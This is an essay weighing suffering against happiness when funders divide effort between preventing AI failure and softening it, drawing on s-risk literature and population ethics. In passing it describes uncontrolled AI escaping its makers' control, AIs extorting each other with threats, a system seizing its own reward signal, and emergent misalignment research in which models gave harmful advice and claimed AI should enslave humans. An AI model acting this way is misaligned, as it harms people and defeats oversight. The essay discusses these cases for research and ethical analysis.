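# Weighing suffering against happiness when dividing effort between preventing AI failure and softening it

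## Preventing AI failure, softening it, and why the value of suffering matters

Most people who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) focus on prevention, which means making AI failure less likely. A much smaller group works on softening, which means making AI failure less bad if it happens. AI failure means that advanced AI escapes its makers' control, or never had the values they intended, and the good future they hoped for does not come. Money and researchers are scarce, so somebody has to decide how to divide them between prevention and softening. That decision depends partly on the old ethical question of how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering.

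The core of prevention is alignment research, the attempt to build AI systems that reliably pursue what their makers intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers defining a system's purpose, designing and building the system to fit it, and then checking that the result meets the specification. It also covers methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of a system.

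Baumann's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* compares softening to fire suppression. A backup generator keeps a critical system running when the main supply fails, while a fire suppression system only limits the damage once something burns. Softening is the search for measures that would similarly limit the damage from an AI failure. Its advocates also call these measures "fail-safe".

### What a failure can contain

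Softening AI failure is worth the effort only if some failures do more harm than others. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, argues that AI outcomes differ enormously in how much harm they do, and sorts the bad ones into three types.

A controlled AI can still cause terrible outcomes if its makers choose terrible goals. It might ignore the suffering of every nonhuman mind. It might punish a group its makers hate, or give each living person a planet or a galaxy with no rules about what may happen there, and some of those people would enjoy cruelty. Alignment research doesn't protect against these outcomes, because the AI is doing what its makers intended. Gloor proposes spreading better values, promoting cooperation between people whose values differ, and supporting whichever AI project has the best values. He does not count these as fail-safe measures.

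In a near miss, the makers saw the dangers, tried to get the goals right and came close. Gloor imagines an AI that wants to create humanlike beings and to give them conditions that its programmers thought good. A programming mistake or an unforeseen loophole makes the conditions miserable, and the AI, being a maximiser, fills as much of the universe as it can with wretched creatures. (Partial success at alignment might therefore add suffering.)

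Uncontrolled AI has goals that nobody intended, and Gloor thinks these would probably have nothing to do with sentient beings. Any suffering would be a by-product of pursuing them. To expand into space, the AI would need programs that act as workers and scientists, and these might be able to suffer. It might simulate the evolution of life many times to learn how common aliens are and what they are likely to want, in such detail that the simulated animals feel pain. It might also fight other AIs for resources. The argument that such programs would suffer at all is thin, as Gloor more or less admits. He notes that evolution produced many sentient minds, which "weakly suggests" that some of the easiest ways to build a mind also give it the capacity to suffer. He also leaves open whether occasional suffering would make a worker program better at its job.

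The scale of the possible suffering makes even a thin argument worth attention. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one mind in a trillion suffered, that star would hold ten trillion sufferers, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive. Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than Earth has seen so far. In a very large future, even a mostly happy galactic civilisation might meet that definition. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, defines an s-risk more strictly, as a risk of suffering that is large compared with all other suffering one expects in the future. An AI failure that also creates suffering on an astronomical scale is a severe failure.

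Two failures can kill exactly the same people and still lie far apart on this measure. Gloor, who credits the idea to Carl Shulman, compares a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, with a "paperclip protector", which cares only about keeping one paperclip safe. Suppose that each exterminates humanity and takes over the same resources, and that the same small share of each one's computations can suffer. The maximiser grudges every gram that does not become a paperclip and spends, say, 0.1% of its resources on planning and simulation. The protector has almost nothing else to spend on, so it puts half of its resources into computations that might help it foresee threats. The protector's universe then contains 500 times as much suffering. Anyone who counts only human survival, or only the loss of the good future, will score the two outcomes alike. (The percentages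 are invented, and even the direction is open to doubt: Gloor notes that a protector might be easier to strike deals with, and might take up some maximising on another AI's behalf.)

### Measures that limit the damage

Gloor's best-known proposals are called "graceful fails". They are meant to improve what follows a failure without changing its probability. The easiest to picture is a backup goal. Designers give the AI layered goals, with the ambitious aim on top. If that aim fails certain safety criteria, the AI switches to a simpler, more modest goal. Baumann adds that the backup goal could be risk-averse, so that the AI would rather compromise with other powerful agents than fight them.

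There are two clear difficulties: someone has to choose the safety criteria, and the switch has to trip in the right circumstances, when other things have already gone wrong. Sotala and Gloor point to a more serious one. If an AI's fallback goal were to reduce suffering, and several superintelligent AIs existed, the others could threaten to create suffering to extort concessions from it, so the obvious choice of fallback goal may be a bad one.

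Graceful fails are easiest to arrange among researchers who already worry about safety. For other researchers, Gloor suggests testing early systems on dummy goals, which are easy to program, interesting enough to show progress in general intelligence, and fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly becomes superintelligent overnight. Baumann's "benign test environments" apply the same idea to the environments in which developers test a system. For instance, an environment that gives the AI no reason to model other minds would keep it from simulating people in detail and from engaging in extortion.

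Some softening is almost ordinary safety research with different priorities. Gloor proposes that researchers first solve the alignment problems that lead to the worst near misses if neglected, and first apply control methods to the kinds of AI whose failures would contain the most suffering. In 2016 he suspected that these kinds included systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system to train it. A system that learns to seize its own reward signal has very few other goals, and so resembles the paperclip protector.

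Gloor expects softening AI failure to be easier than preventing it because utopia requires several things to go right together: the right people must build the AI, know how to give it values, have a satisfactory account of what those values are, and avoid many technical failure modes. Avoiding the worst outcomes requires much less. This is a fair reason to think that more outcomes would count as success, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to bring one about, and Baumann concedes that many of his suggestions, perhaps all, may prove infeasible. According to DiGiovanni's guide, the worst s-risks are also much less likely than human extinction, so a measure against them will usually go unused. However, few people have worked on such measures, so the easy opportunities are more likely to remain.

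### Softening work in 2025 and 2026

The field is still tiny. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the British charity that published Gloor's report, has partly shifted its focus from backup goals to how current language models behave and how future ones will bargain. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports leadership changes and a target of $400,000 in donations for its 2026 plans.

The charity's experiments concern personas, bundles of traits that tend to appear together in a language model. They grew out of a finding called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models only to write insecure computer code, and the models became malicious in general, giving harmful advice and claiming that AI should enslave humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page reports that up to 50% of answers were misaligned in some cases. It also describes a countermeasure called inoculation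 prompting, in which researchers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait. When they later remove the instruction, the trait largely disappears. In a toy test, a model was trained only on Spanish answers written in capital letters, together with an instruction to speak Spanish. It learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. According to 2026 work described on the same page, prompts resembling the instruction can still bring the unwanted trait back.

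The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* puts more emphasis on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, the traits that link this work to astronomical suffering. It acknowledges that nobody has access to the future systems that matter. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, expect that keeping malicious personas from emerging would probably reduce both existential risk and s-risk, which would place this work in both the prevention and the softening budgets.

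Work on AI conflict is a purer case of softening. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) starts with two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, they are locked into demands that cannot both be met. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. For example, the AIs might agree to simulate the war that would follow a breakdown and accept the simulated result instead of fighting. Or an AI might give its successor a surrogate goal, which the successor cares about slightly more than its original goal, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor targets the surrogate. Neither approach requires a party to lower its demands.

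So far this work consists mostly of theory and of plans to test whether current models reason badly about such bargains and to ask AI companies to keep the option open. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs would probably adopt these arrangements unprompted, so the work matters only if someone rules them out first. The charity's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* estimates that the whole area has about two and a half full-time workers.

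### An exchange rate between happiness and suffering

Gloor claims that virtually every value system would welcome, or at worst tolerate, fail-safe measures that soften AI failure, and this seems right. People disagree when softening competes with prevention for money. The benefit of prevention is largely happiness, because a lower chance of failure means a better chance of a flourishing future, whereas the benefit of softening is the suffering it averts. To compare the two, one must decide how much happiness matters as much as averting a given amount of suffering.

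Call it the exchange rate, k: the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, suggests estimating it with a thought experiment. You may create a world in which X people live in a utopia, free of involuntary suffering, while another 100 people suffer extremely. What is the smallest X for which you would create it? Someone who answers 10,000 wants a hundred utopian lives for each life of extreme suffering, which is an exchange rate of 100 in those particular units. (With other kinds of happiness and suffering the same person might give quite another number.)

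Althaus pairs this with the expected ratio, which is how much happiness the future will contain, in expectation, for each unit of suffering. Unlike the exchange rate, which is a judgement about what matters, the expected ratio is a forecast. Althaus calls the exchange rate the N-ratio and the expected ratio the E-ratio, but he words them one way round in his summary and the other way round in his main text, so it is safer to rely on the meanings than on the labels.

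Whether the future has positive value depends on the expected ratio of happiness to suffering and on the exchange rate k, the number of units of happiness needed to balance one unit of suffering. If H is the expected happiness and S the expected suffering, the future's value is H − kS, which is positive exactly when H/S is greater than k. Suppose we expect 1,000 units of happiness per unit of suffering. For each unit of suffering in it, the future is then worth 1,000 − 100 = 900 at an exchange rate of 100, but 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000 at an exchange rate of 10,000. Althaus infers that the further the expected ratio exceeds the exchange rate, the more one should favour reducing the risk of extinction, and that when the ratio is below the exchange rate, reducing s-risks or otherwise improving the future's quality becomes more attractive.

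He calls this reasoning "rather simplistic", and it needs particular care when applied to AI. A failed AI keeps acting after humanity is gone, and what it builds may suffer, so preventing AI failure can avert suffering as well as preserve happiness. Nor can a funder work out what the next million dollars will achieve from whether the future is good or bad overall. Someone with an exchange rate of 10 and an optimistic forecast might still prefer softening if prevention had already received so much money that more would do little.

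How high might k go? Ord (2013), in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, sorts the views that put suffering first into four:

- Absolute: only suffering counts.
- Lexical: happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight.
- Lexical threshold: there is some amount of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh.
- Weak: both count and suffering counts for more, at an exchange rate or perhaps according to some more complicated function.

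Classical utilitarianism is the symmetric case, with k equal to 1. In Sotala and Gloor's illustration, it may treat 10^20 happy lives as exactly as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. On a weak view with k at 100, it would take 10^22 happy lives to balance the same misery. On a lexical view, no number of happy lives would be enough, so k is effectively infinite and happiness only breaks ties. On the absolute view, happiness doesn't even break ties. A threshold view has no single k, since k may be finite for a headache and infinite for torture.

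Ord set out to refute all four, and Knutsson (2016) replies that Ord makes strong claims without sufficient caveats or pointers to publications that challenge them. The classification doesn't depend on which of them is right. Ord also finds it perfectly reasonable for a classical utilitarian to weigh happiness and suffering equally and still concentrate on suffering, because relieving it is more effective in many common cases. Likewise, a funder with k at 1 could back softening purely because it is cheap. A preference for softening therefore doesn't prove a high exchange rate, and the effect of k has to be separated from the effect of cost. With a fixed budget and fixed empirical estimates, how does the best division between prevention and softening change as k rises from 1 towards infinity?

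## What a ratio of suffering to happiness measures

The claim that suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness (k = 100) has no definite meaning until somebody fixes how much pain makes one unit of suffering and how much pleasure makes one unit of happiness. These units have to be set before asking what happens as k rises to 100.

Suppose, using purely illustrative figures, that a woman would go through an hour of passing a kidney stone in return for 200 hours of dinners with close friends, but no fewer. Measured in hours, her exchange rate is 200. Now suppose she rates how intense each experience feels, and gives the kidney stone 10 units an hour and the dinners 2. The dinners then contain 400 units of happiness and the hour of pain contains 10 units of suffering, so her exchange rate is 40. She could also let her choices set the size of the pain. Since she demands 400 units of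 happiness in return for that hour, the hour would count as 400 units of suffering, and the same preference would give an exchange rate of 1, the same as a classical utilitarian's.

Suppose somebody now offers her 300 hours of dinners for the hour of pain.

| Scale | Happiness | Suffering | Expected ratio | Exchange rate (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 300 | 1 | 300 | 200 |
| Felt intensity | 600 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
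| What she would trade | 600 | 400 | 1.5 | 1 |

She should accept on every scale, because the expected ratio is always one and a half times the exchange rate. But both must be in the same units. Someone who compared her expected ratio in felt intensity (60) with her exchange rate in hours (200) would wrongly conclude that she should refuse.

### Whether weak and symmetric views really differ

Philosophers often draw the difference between these views as a graph, with the amount of happiness or suffering along the bottom and its value for the world up the side. A symmetric view is a straight line through zero, while a weak view has a steeper line on the suffering side. Knutsson points out that this graph assumes happiness and suffering lie on one scale with a true zero, so that "twice as much" means something. It also assumes that their amounts are facts, which observers with different values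 could agree on. If the view is to cover more than one person, the amounts must also be comparable between people.

Knutsson doubts that amounts of happiness and suffering are matters of fact. He imagines two observers who know everything about the mental states of the same people and agree on who is happier than whom. One thinks that a depressed person on the verge of suicide feels as bad as a researcher feels good when she makes the discovery she has worked for all her life. The other thinks that matching that misery would take a far greater happiness, such as a heroin rush or perhaps something no human has ever felt. The observers can draw the same straight line and still disagree about where on it to put the people.

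If Knutsson is right, the felt-intensity row of the table is not a neutral measurement, because the woman's ratings already reflect some of her values. Parfit openly accepts this in a passage Knutsson quotes. He counts a pleasure as greater than a pain if we have reason to choose both together over neither, as when someone endures intense cold on a summit for the view. This definition makes everyone's exchange rate 1.

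Brian Tomasik, an essayist who gives priority to preventing extreme suffering, shows how easily one person can fit both descriptions. Tomasik (2013), in *Am I NLU or NU?*, recalls having thought of himself as a "negative-leaning utilitarian", by which he meant a classical utilitarian who assigns very large negative values to torture. One could equally call that a weak view with a high k. (By 2013 he was no longer sure that any number of days in heaven could make up for a day in hell.)

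Someone who demands 200 hours of dinners and someone who would settle for five will still want to spend money differently, whatever they call themselves. Knutsson keeps the labels as a rough guide to who tends to judge suffering more severely when looking at similar facts. Some philosophers, including Jamie Mayerfeld and Torbjörn Tännsjö, do hold that the amounts of suffering and happiness are facts and can be measured in the necessary way. Mayerfeld gives more weight to suffering while Tännsjö weighs the two equally, so their dispute is about how to weigh given amounts.

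Ord presents the lack of a natural unit as a reason to think that weak views are incoherent. Knutsson replies that a symmetric view needs the unit just as much, since nobody can give equal weight to equal amounts without knowing which amounts are equal. This reply seems decisive, because a k of 1 depends on the choice of units as much as a k of 100 does, and so has no special claim to be the neutral starting point.

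### Looking for a natural unit

A value-free unit would settle what the numbers mean. The best known of several candidates goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881. It counts the smallest change in pleasure or displeasure that a person can notice as one unit, so an experience twenty such steps below neutral measures −20. Tännsjö defends a refined version that also counts differences too small to notice directly.

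Knutsson admires the clarity of this proposal but rejects it. Fish can't report what they notice. A person who reports that things have become slightly worse may be evaluating the change as well as detecting it. Most seriously, someone who can distinguish twice as many grades of displeasure may be more discriminating without suffering twice as badly. Tännsjö accepts that sensitive people count for more and sees nothing wrong with it. That answer is tolerable for humans, who presumably differ within limits, but much harder to accept for artificial minds, because a designer could multiply a program's measured suffering by giving it finer gradations of displeasure.

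A brain scanner wouldn't help either, because someone would have to answer the original question before calibrating it. They would have to decide which brain process counts as twice as much suffering as another counts as happiness.

Benthamite, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes defining the units by an amount of matter instead. One unit of happiness is the happiest brain that a fixed number of elementary particles can form, and one unit of suffering is the most miserable brain that the same number can form. These definitions make "one unit of suffering outweighs two of happiness" a coherent statement. But one commenter objected that there may be too many such units, each implying its own exchange rate, and another asked which number of particles to use if happiness doesn't grow in proportion to it. Benthamite conceded both points.

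Philosophers also disagree about whether pleasure and pain lie on one scale. Moen's *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends the view that they are opposite sides of a single dimension of experience, while Shriver's *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* rejects it.

Even when happiness and suffering share a single scale, the ratio between them depends on where zero is set. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, considers a simple learning program that receives rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose it receives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If 0.5 is neutral, it has 0.5 units of pleasure and 0.2 of pain, an expected ratio of pleasure to pain of 2.5. If 1 is neutral, it has 1.2 units of pain and no pleasure. The program behaves identically in both cases. For a future that may contain enormous numbers of such programs, the choice of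 zero could matter more than any plausible dispute about k.

### Tomasik's asymmetry, and a reply

Tomasik thinks that some possible mind could feel a pleasure as intense as the pain of burning to death, and he doesn't base his priority for suffering on a claim that pain is stronger by nature. He finds that most of what pain and pleasure do in a brain, such as directing attention, laying down memories and teaching the animal to avoid or repeat an action, could work equally well with the sign reversed. Hormones and heart rate may not reverse so neatly, but he doubts that they matter much morally.

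He still denies that this pleasure would matter as much. His test case is a button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the torture and the bliss matched in intensity as closely as possible. Tomasik finds it obvious that one shouldn't press it. This is a claim about moral weight with intensity held equal, which is what k is supposed to express, and anyone who shares his reaction has a k above 2 for torture on that scale. (He guesses that at least half of people would agree, but he hadn't surveyed them.)

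Ord objects that Tomasik substitutes his own tastes for other people's. My disliking mushrooms doesn't make them bad for you, and in the same way we should measure suffering on the sufferer's own scale. Tomasik replies that the sufferer has no single scale. A person may calmly agree to be tortured for a later reward and then, during the torture, be willing to give up all future pleasure to make it stop. Memory can't resolve the conflict, because people forget how bad the pain was. Somebody has to choose which judgment to accept, and Tomasik accepts the one the person makes in agony.

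The best reply came from Tomasik's own readers. A pleasure might be so intense that the person feeling it would accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it. If a person in agony can veto a bargain, a person in bliss should be able to approve one. Tomasik grants that the two positions have the same form and says he prefers his because it fits his intuitions. That concession gives up the argument from the sufferer's own scale. His high weight on suffering then rests on cases like the button, and he gives a funder who would press it no further reason not to.

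These intuitions may also come from unequal experience of pain and pleasure. The worst human pains may be much more intense than the best human pleasures, so people who think they are weighing equal amounts may be comparing torture, which they can partly imagine, with an equally intense bliss that they can't imagine. Tomasik suggests comparing milder feelings, such as the fear of a frightening interrogation and the joy of a reunited couple kissing, but he admits that the fear is probably still more intense.

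### Weight, yield and quantity

That suspicion draws considerably on Shulman (2012), *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*. Shulman imagines computers built to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he calls hedonium, and computers built to do the same for pain, which he calls dolorium. If a civilisation spent a substantial share of a galaxy's resources on either, ordinary human and animal feelings would make up very little of the total. Net pleasure would be roughly the expected quantity of hedonium times its pleasure per joule, minus the expected quantity of dolorium times its pain per joule.

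By default, Shulman expects the two yields to be equal. Evolution made severe pain stronger than great pleasure because an animal loses all its future offspring if it dies of an injury, but gains only a chance of some from a single mating. A designer who sets pleasure or pain to the maximum has no such reason to make pain stronger. One commenter objected that stimulating a few nerves can easily cause horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that this also reflects evolution, since damage happens in one place and is easy to detect, and that artificial minds need not work the same way.

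In a 2017 reply, Knutsson asks what the yields measure. He compares this to asking whether a joule produces more units of fear or of pride, which nobody can answer without knowing what the units are. He adds that Shulman leaves out the cost of designing the machines, which might be lower for pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, raises a more basic doubt by pointing to some Epicurean views on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, so no pleasure could match the worst pain.

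Shulman's argument is a good reason not to infer the limits of possible minds from human biology. It is much weaker as evidence that the limits of suffering and happiness are equal, because it mostly removes a reason to expect a difference. It also concerns machines built to feel. If an uncontrolled AI creates suffering only as a by-product of its worker programs and simulations, what matters is how much suffering those programs happen to produce, and Shulman's symmetry is little help in estimating that.

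So a remark like "suffering is a hundred times worse" can run together three separate quantities:

- moral weight, which is k;
- yield: how many units of happiness or suffering a given amount of energy or computation produces;
- quantity: how much energy or computation the future will devote to each.

In H − kS, H and S already account for how much energy is spent and how much happiness or suffering each joule produces, so these should not be counted again in k. Suppose 1,000 joules will go to producing happiness for every joule that goes to producing suffering. A joule produces either one unit of happiness or ten units of suffering, and k is 10. Then H is 1,000, S is 10, and the value is 1,000 − 10 × 10 = 900.

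Now suppose the modeller got k by asking how many joules of blissful computing would make up for one joule of miserable computing. Someone with the same values answers 100, which is ten for the yield times ten for the weight. If the modeller uses k = 100 but leaves S at 10, the value falls to 1,000 − 100 × 10 = 0. This counts the low yield of happiness twice and makes a clearly good future look worthless. A k of 100 would work if the modeller also measured happiness and suffering in joules, since 1,000 − 100 × 1 is again 900.

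Moral weight can also be counted twice, because, as Shulman notes, some people build a moral weighting into their unit of pain. In the kidney stone example, the woman's hour of pain contains 400 units of suffering when measured by what she would trade. A modeller who multiplies this by 40, her exchange rate for felt intensity, gets 16,000 units, or 8,000 hours of dinners, although she asked for 200 hours.

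Counting quantity in k is a less obvious mistake. The future may well contain a great deal of suffering, which is a reason to raise S. Someone who gives suffering extra weight for that reason, by raising k, will overrate softening even if every empirical estimate in the model is sound.

### When the rate depends on the severity

So far k has been one number for all suffering, but Althaus gives a case that one number can't fit. Anna would accept one minute of torture only in exchange for many years of flourishing, but she would accept a week of depression for a single hour of flourishing. If "many years" means ten, her exchange rate in clock time is about 5.3 million for torture and 1/168 for depression. Averaging these rates wouldn't describe her preferences. At her torture rate, it would take about 100,000 years of flourishing to outweigh a week of depression, while at her depression rate,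 about a third of a second of flourishing would make up for a minute of torture.

Althaus suggests finding out how common such people are by giving a few hundred respondents some thirty dilemmas and ranking them on each. If those who demand an unusually large amount of happiness in one dilemma tend to do so in the others, the idea of a general ratio has some use. This pattern would show that some people are consistently more averse to suffering than others, but not that any of them applies the same rate to a headache and to torture, as a model with one k assumes.

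The obvious remedy is a schedule that shows how much of some reference happiness it takes to outweigh an hour of suffering at each level of severity. The example below applies an invented schedule to two AI failures that each contain a million hours of suffering.

| Severity | Hours of happiness needed per hour | Hours in failure A | Hours in failure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
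| Severe | 10 | 99,000 | 90,000 |
| Extreme | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Failure A would take about 11.9 million hours of happiness to outweigh, and failure B about 101.8 million. Someone who summed up this schedule in one number would report a k of about 12 for A and 102 for B, even though their values hadn't changed. The gap comes entirely from 9,000 hours, less than 1% of the total, that are severe in A and extreme in B.

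This matters a good deal for softening, which may leave the amount of suffering alone and make the worst of it less bad. Suppose that a fail-safe measure turned half of B's extreme hours into severe ones. The happiness needed to outweigh B would fall by nearly half. A model that multiplied total hours by a fixed k would show no benefit at all, since there would still be a million hours. (Counting felt intensity instead of hours would capture some of the benefit, but only as much as the intensity scale gives to the difference between severe and extreme.)

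The amount of happiness needed to outweigh suffering can rise smoothly as the suffering gets more severe, jump, or become infinite at some severity, as it does on a threshold view. In some of the graphs that Knutsson describes, each further unit of a person's happiness adds less value than the one before, so more happiness is needed if it goes to people who are already very happy.

Anyone putting k into a model therefore has to specify which pain and which pleasure it compares, how intense each is and how long it lasts, and where the neutral point lies. They should also specify who made the judgement and what question they were answering. Althaus expects answers to depend on whether the same person suffers and benefits, and on whether the question is about creating a world or preserving one. If k came from a choice between machines or whole populations, it may already include a yield or quantity,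 which the modeller has to remove unless H and S are also measured in machines or populations. Averaging several possible values of k makes sense only after converting them all to the same units.

No measurement can currently supply all of this. Knutsson would be content with a modeller who said, "I am essentially making up numbers that express my subjective values." Such numbers can still guide a decision, as long as the forecasts of happiness and suffering use the same made-up units.

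## How large a finite ratio might be

Once the units are fixed, someone still has to choose k. A weak view sets it above 1 but below infinity, and needs an argument for doing so, since classical utilitarians also think suffering is bad. Ord wrote in 2013 that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism, the family of views that put suffering first. Knutsson replies with a list of names that includes Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who started from "the firm intuition that unhappiness and suffering have greater weight than happiness". The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* adds that many philosophers accept this asymmetry while rejecting utilitarianism. However, a list of supporters doesn't justify setting k above 1 or show how large it should be.

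### Suffering as a call for help

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote in 1945 that suffering "makes a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help". He saw no similar call to make a man happier when he is already doing well. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Someone who suffers has a claim on other people's help.
2. Someone who is doing well but could be happier has no such claim, or a much weaker one.
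3. The stronger the claim, the more it matters morally to meet it.

If all three are true, relieving suffering matters more than adding an equal amount of happiness. Jamie Mayerfeld calls this priority a moral asymmetry (*The Moral Asymmetry of Happiness and Suffering*, 1996).

Ord's objection bears on the third premise. He points out that many people believe we have a duty to prevent suffering but no duty to increase happiness, and still think that happiness is good and can outweigh suffering. For them, making others happier is admirable but optional. Knutsson cites a milder position, which James Griffin called the Weak Negative Doctrine, that we have both duties but the duty to promote happiness is weaker. Someone could accept that doctrine and still set k at 1, because the exchange rate compares how good and bad outcomes are, not how strong our duties are.

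The second premise may support too strong a conclusion. The Center for Reducing Suffering defends the premise by arguing that there is nothing wrong with a neutral state that could have been intensely happy, so improving it isn't urgent. If that is right, missing happiness has no weight and k is infinite, not 10 or 100. Popper thought that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially someone else's pain. A defender of a finite k has to hold that missing happiness matters somewhat, and the argument from urgency doesn't show how much.

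Popper's contrast also varies both whether a person is suffering and how well off they are. *Compassionate Principlism*, a paper in bioethics, illustrates the moral asymmetry with the duty to feed a starving man before a fat one. The starving man is suffering, but he is also much worse off. Ord separates the two with a choice between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would rather help the wretched person, or who hesitates, is at least partly concerned for the worse off. Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, explains that concern without giving suffering any special weight.

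This is a good test, and it weakens Popper's example, but it matters less to the choice between prevention and softening. The minds that suffer in a severe failure would be among the worst off, and the inhabitants of a flourishing future would be among the best off, so a prioritarian would divide the money much as if k were above 1.

### Severity and quantity

Another argument is that people's worst pains seem more intense than their best pleasures, but a model that counts felt intensity already includes that difference in S.

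For k to exceed 1 at equal intensity, badness has to increase faster than goodness as feelings get stronger. The psychologists Rozin and Royzman describe a similar pattern in people's reactions to events, which they call the greater steepness of negative gradients. Stuart Rachels makes the claim about value itself. In a note that Knutsson quotes, he judges that a person is better off with a neutral experience than with suffering and ecstasy for equal lengths of time, but again he gives no number.

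The ratio k may also depend on how many lives are involved. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka has argued that happy lives plausibly add less and less value as their number grows, and he seems sympathetic to the idea that misery loses its badness more slowly, if at all. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of happy lives grows with the square root of their number, while every miserable life counts in full. Balancing 100 miserable lives then takes 10,000 happy ones, or 100 for each miserable one. Balancing 10 billion miserable lives takes 10^20 happy ones, or 10 billion for each. On such a view, someone with a moderate k for a population the size of a village would have an enormous k for the outcomes of advanced AI.

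It is hard to explain why one person's happiness should be worth less because strangers elsewhere are happy. Parfit wrote that "the badness of extra suffering never declines". He found diminishing value more plausible for pleasure than for suffering, but in the end rejected it because of its implications.

### Trades within a life

People also weigh happiness against suffering when they choose for themselves. Tomasik asked 99 people whether they would accept one minute of extreme suffering for extra happy years of life. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, about 45% answered that no number of years would be enough, which implies no finite k. If people are good judges of their own lives, and outsiders should weigh experiences as the people who have them do, these answers support a k well above 1, at least for extreme suffering.

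Ord bases his main argument against weak views on trades that people accept, such as going to the gym or sprinting for the bus to reach the theatre on time. He proposes measuring happiness and suffering by how much they add to or take away from a person's wellbeing, so that one unit of each cancels out for that person. Suppose that suffering matters ten times as much morally (k = 10), and that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. Each person would end up 5 units better off, but under the weak view each trade is worth 10 − 10 × 5 = −40, so it counts as bad even though everyone wants it and benefits from it. The same problem arises with a lower k. At k = 1.5, for example, a trade of 10 units of suffering for 12 of happiness would count as bad.

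Knutsson doubts the everyday examples. A healthy person may never drop below neutral at the gym, and exercise prevents much later suffering, so even someone who cared only about suffering might go. For a cleaner case, he imagines letting a medical company make you temporarily ill for money, which you then spend on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. It doesn't seem absurd to advise against that. But Ord's argument requires only a possible trade, so it doesn't depend on the gym example.

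Knutsson and the Center for Reducing Suffering both give a better reply, which is to measure happiness and suffering by felt intensity instead, and to hold that suffering is worse for the person who has it than equally intense happiness is good for her. The moral weight on suffering can then match how much worse it is for her. The woman with the kidney stone had an exchange rate of 40 in felt intensity, so a moral k of 40 on the same scale would not forbid any trade she wanted to make.

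This answers Ord, but it also limits k. If the moral rate were 400, trades that are good for her would again count as wrong, unless she is mistaken about her own good. Ord's objection is therefore most useful for setting an upper limit: suffering can't matter more morally, relative to happiness, than it matters for the sufferer's own good.

Knutsson mentions a more drastic way to avoid the objection, which is to deny that anything is good or bad for an individual, as distinct from morally good or bad. This requires giving up the ordinary idea that a life can go well for the person living it.

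The Center for Reducing Suffering also turns the objection against classical utilitarians. Everybody might refuse to accept 5 units of intense suffering in exchange for 10 of intense pleasure, although a classical utilitarian would say they should accept. This is a problem only for classical utilitarians who measure by intensity. One who measures by contribution to wellbeing, as Ord does, would conclude from the refusals that the suffering amounted to more than 5 units.

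A rate for trades within one life might also be wrong for trades between lives. If an AI failure fills the universe with suffering worker programs, none of them gets the happiness that prevention would have secured for others. A prioritarian who gives extra weight to those whose whole lives go badly can approve every trade that improves each person's life and still put the worker programs first. Ord's argument doesn't apply to that view, but it does apply to prioritarians who give suffering extra weight within a life. Tännsjö objects that they might let a patient die even though the rest of her life would contain 100 more units of happiness than of suffering.

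### Whether evolution explains the intuition

Shulman's account of why evolution made severe pain stronger than great pleasure could explain away the asymmetry. If people's intuitions reflect only that difference in intensity, knowing the extremes better might lead them to a k of 1.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* considers rejecting the objection's biological premise because an unusually powerful ancestor could have had a huge number of offspring. It calls this argument unconvincing, since having so many offspring takes continual effort, while a single death prevents any more. It relies more on reports from people who have experienced great pleasure. Roger Thisdell, a meditator, reports many states of unusually intense bliss and still denies that pleasure is a positive good. DiGiovanni keeps his intuition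 even in cases where the pleasure is clearly more intense than the pain. These few people have strong views on the subject, so their reports show that the intuition can survive the correction, but not that it usually would.

The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that most people are at least as far from the worst possible suffering as from the best possible pleasure. Limited experience is a reason to be unsure about k, but not to move it towards 1.

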